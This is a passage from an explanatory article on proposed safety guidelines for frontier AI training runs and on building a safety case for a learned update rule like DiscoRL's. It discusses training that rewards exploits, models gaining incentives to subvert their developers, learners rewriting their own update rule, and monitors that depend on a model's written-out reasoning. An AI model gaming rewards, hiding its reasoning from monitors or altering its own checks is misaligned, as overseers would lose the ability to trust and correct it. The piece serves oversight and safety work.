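The proposal covers how developers train the model's behaviour and how they contain and monitor the model. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague would write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the argument, and each of several senior leaders could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. Developers would also need a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem threatened to invalidate the argument. According to IT之家's *OpenAI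 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, because restoring an earlier version doesn't remove the misaligned model's output from other models' training data.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning runs, not deployment. They would therefore not cover an agent that rewrites its memory while serving customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would be enough for a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

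OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the company has since introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later proposal that companies show that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold. It leaves open who would enforce this.

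### A safety case for a generated update rule

If a developer wrote such a case for a run that uses a rule like DiscoRL's, the argument about containment would change least. Cutting off internet access restricts an agent regardless of which rule trained it, although the developer would still have to test the barriers with agents as capable as those the run might produce.

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning that a model writes out, and a different update rule could produce models that write out less of it. Experience with hand-designed rules would not show whether this happens, so developers would need new evidence that monitoring works.

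The argument about training would be the hardest to make. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to prevent training from rewarding exploits, for example by cleaning datasets and adjusting the graders. With a hand-designed rule, developers can work out roughly which behaviour a given reward will reinforce. But DiscoRL's agents move towards targets produced by a network that no one can fully explain, so inspecting the rewards would not settle what training reinforces. This matters for the outside assessments OpenAI has arranged, because thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one claim Apollo Research will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.

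Developers would have to test that claim by experiment for a generated rule. They could train many small agents in environments with planted exploits and count how often the rule reinforces the exploits. Even if twenty independent runs showed no fault, the fault rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. The result would also apply only to the tasks and run lengths tested.

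If the learner could rewrite its update rule as well, the first rewrite would undermine this evidence. A developer could pause after every rewrite and make the case again, which would amount to batch approval. Or the developer could make the case about the gate instead of the rule, and would have to show that the learner can't alter the gate, that the tests are fresh and that rollback works. Developers could measure how well the gate detects faults by submitting deliberately damaged updates and counting how many pass, but this would cover only the kinds of damage they had thought of.
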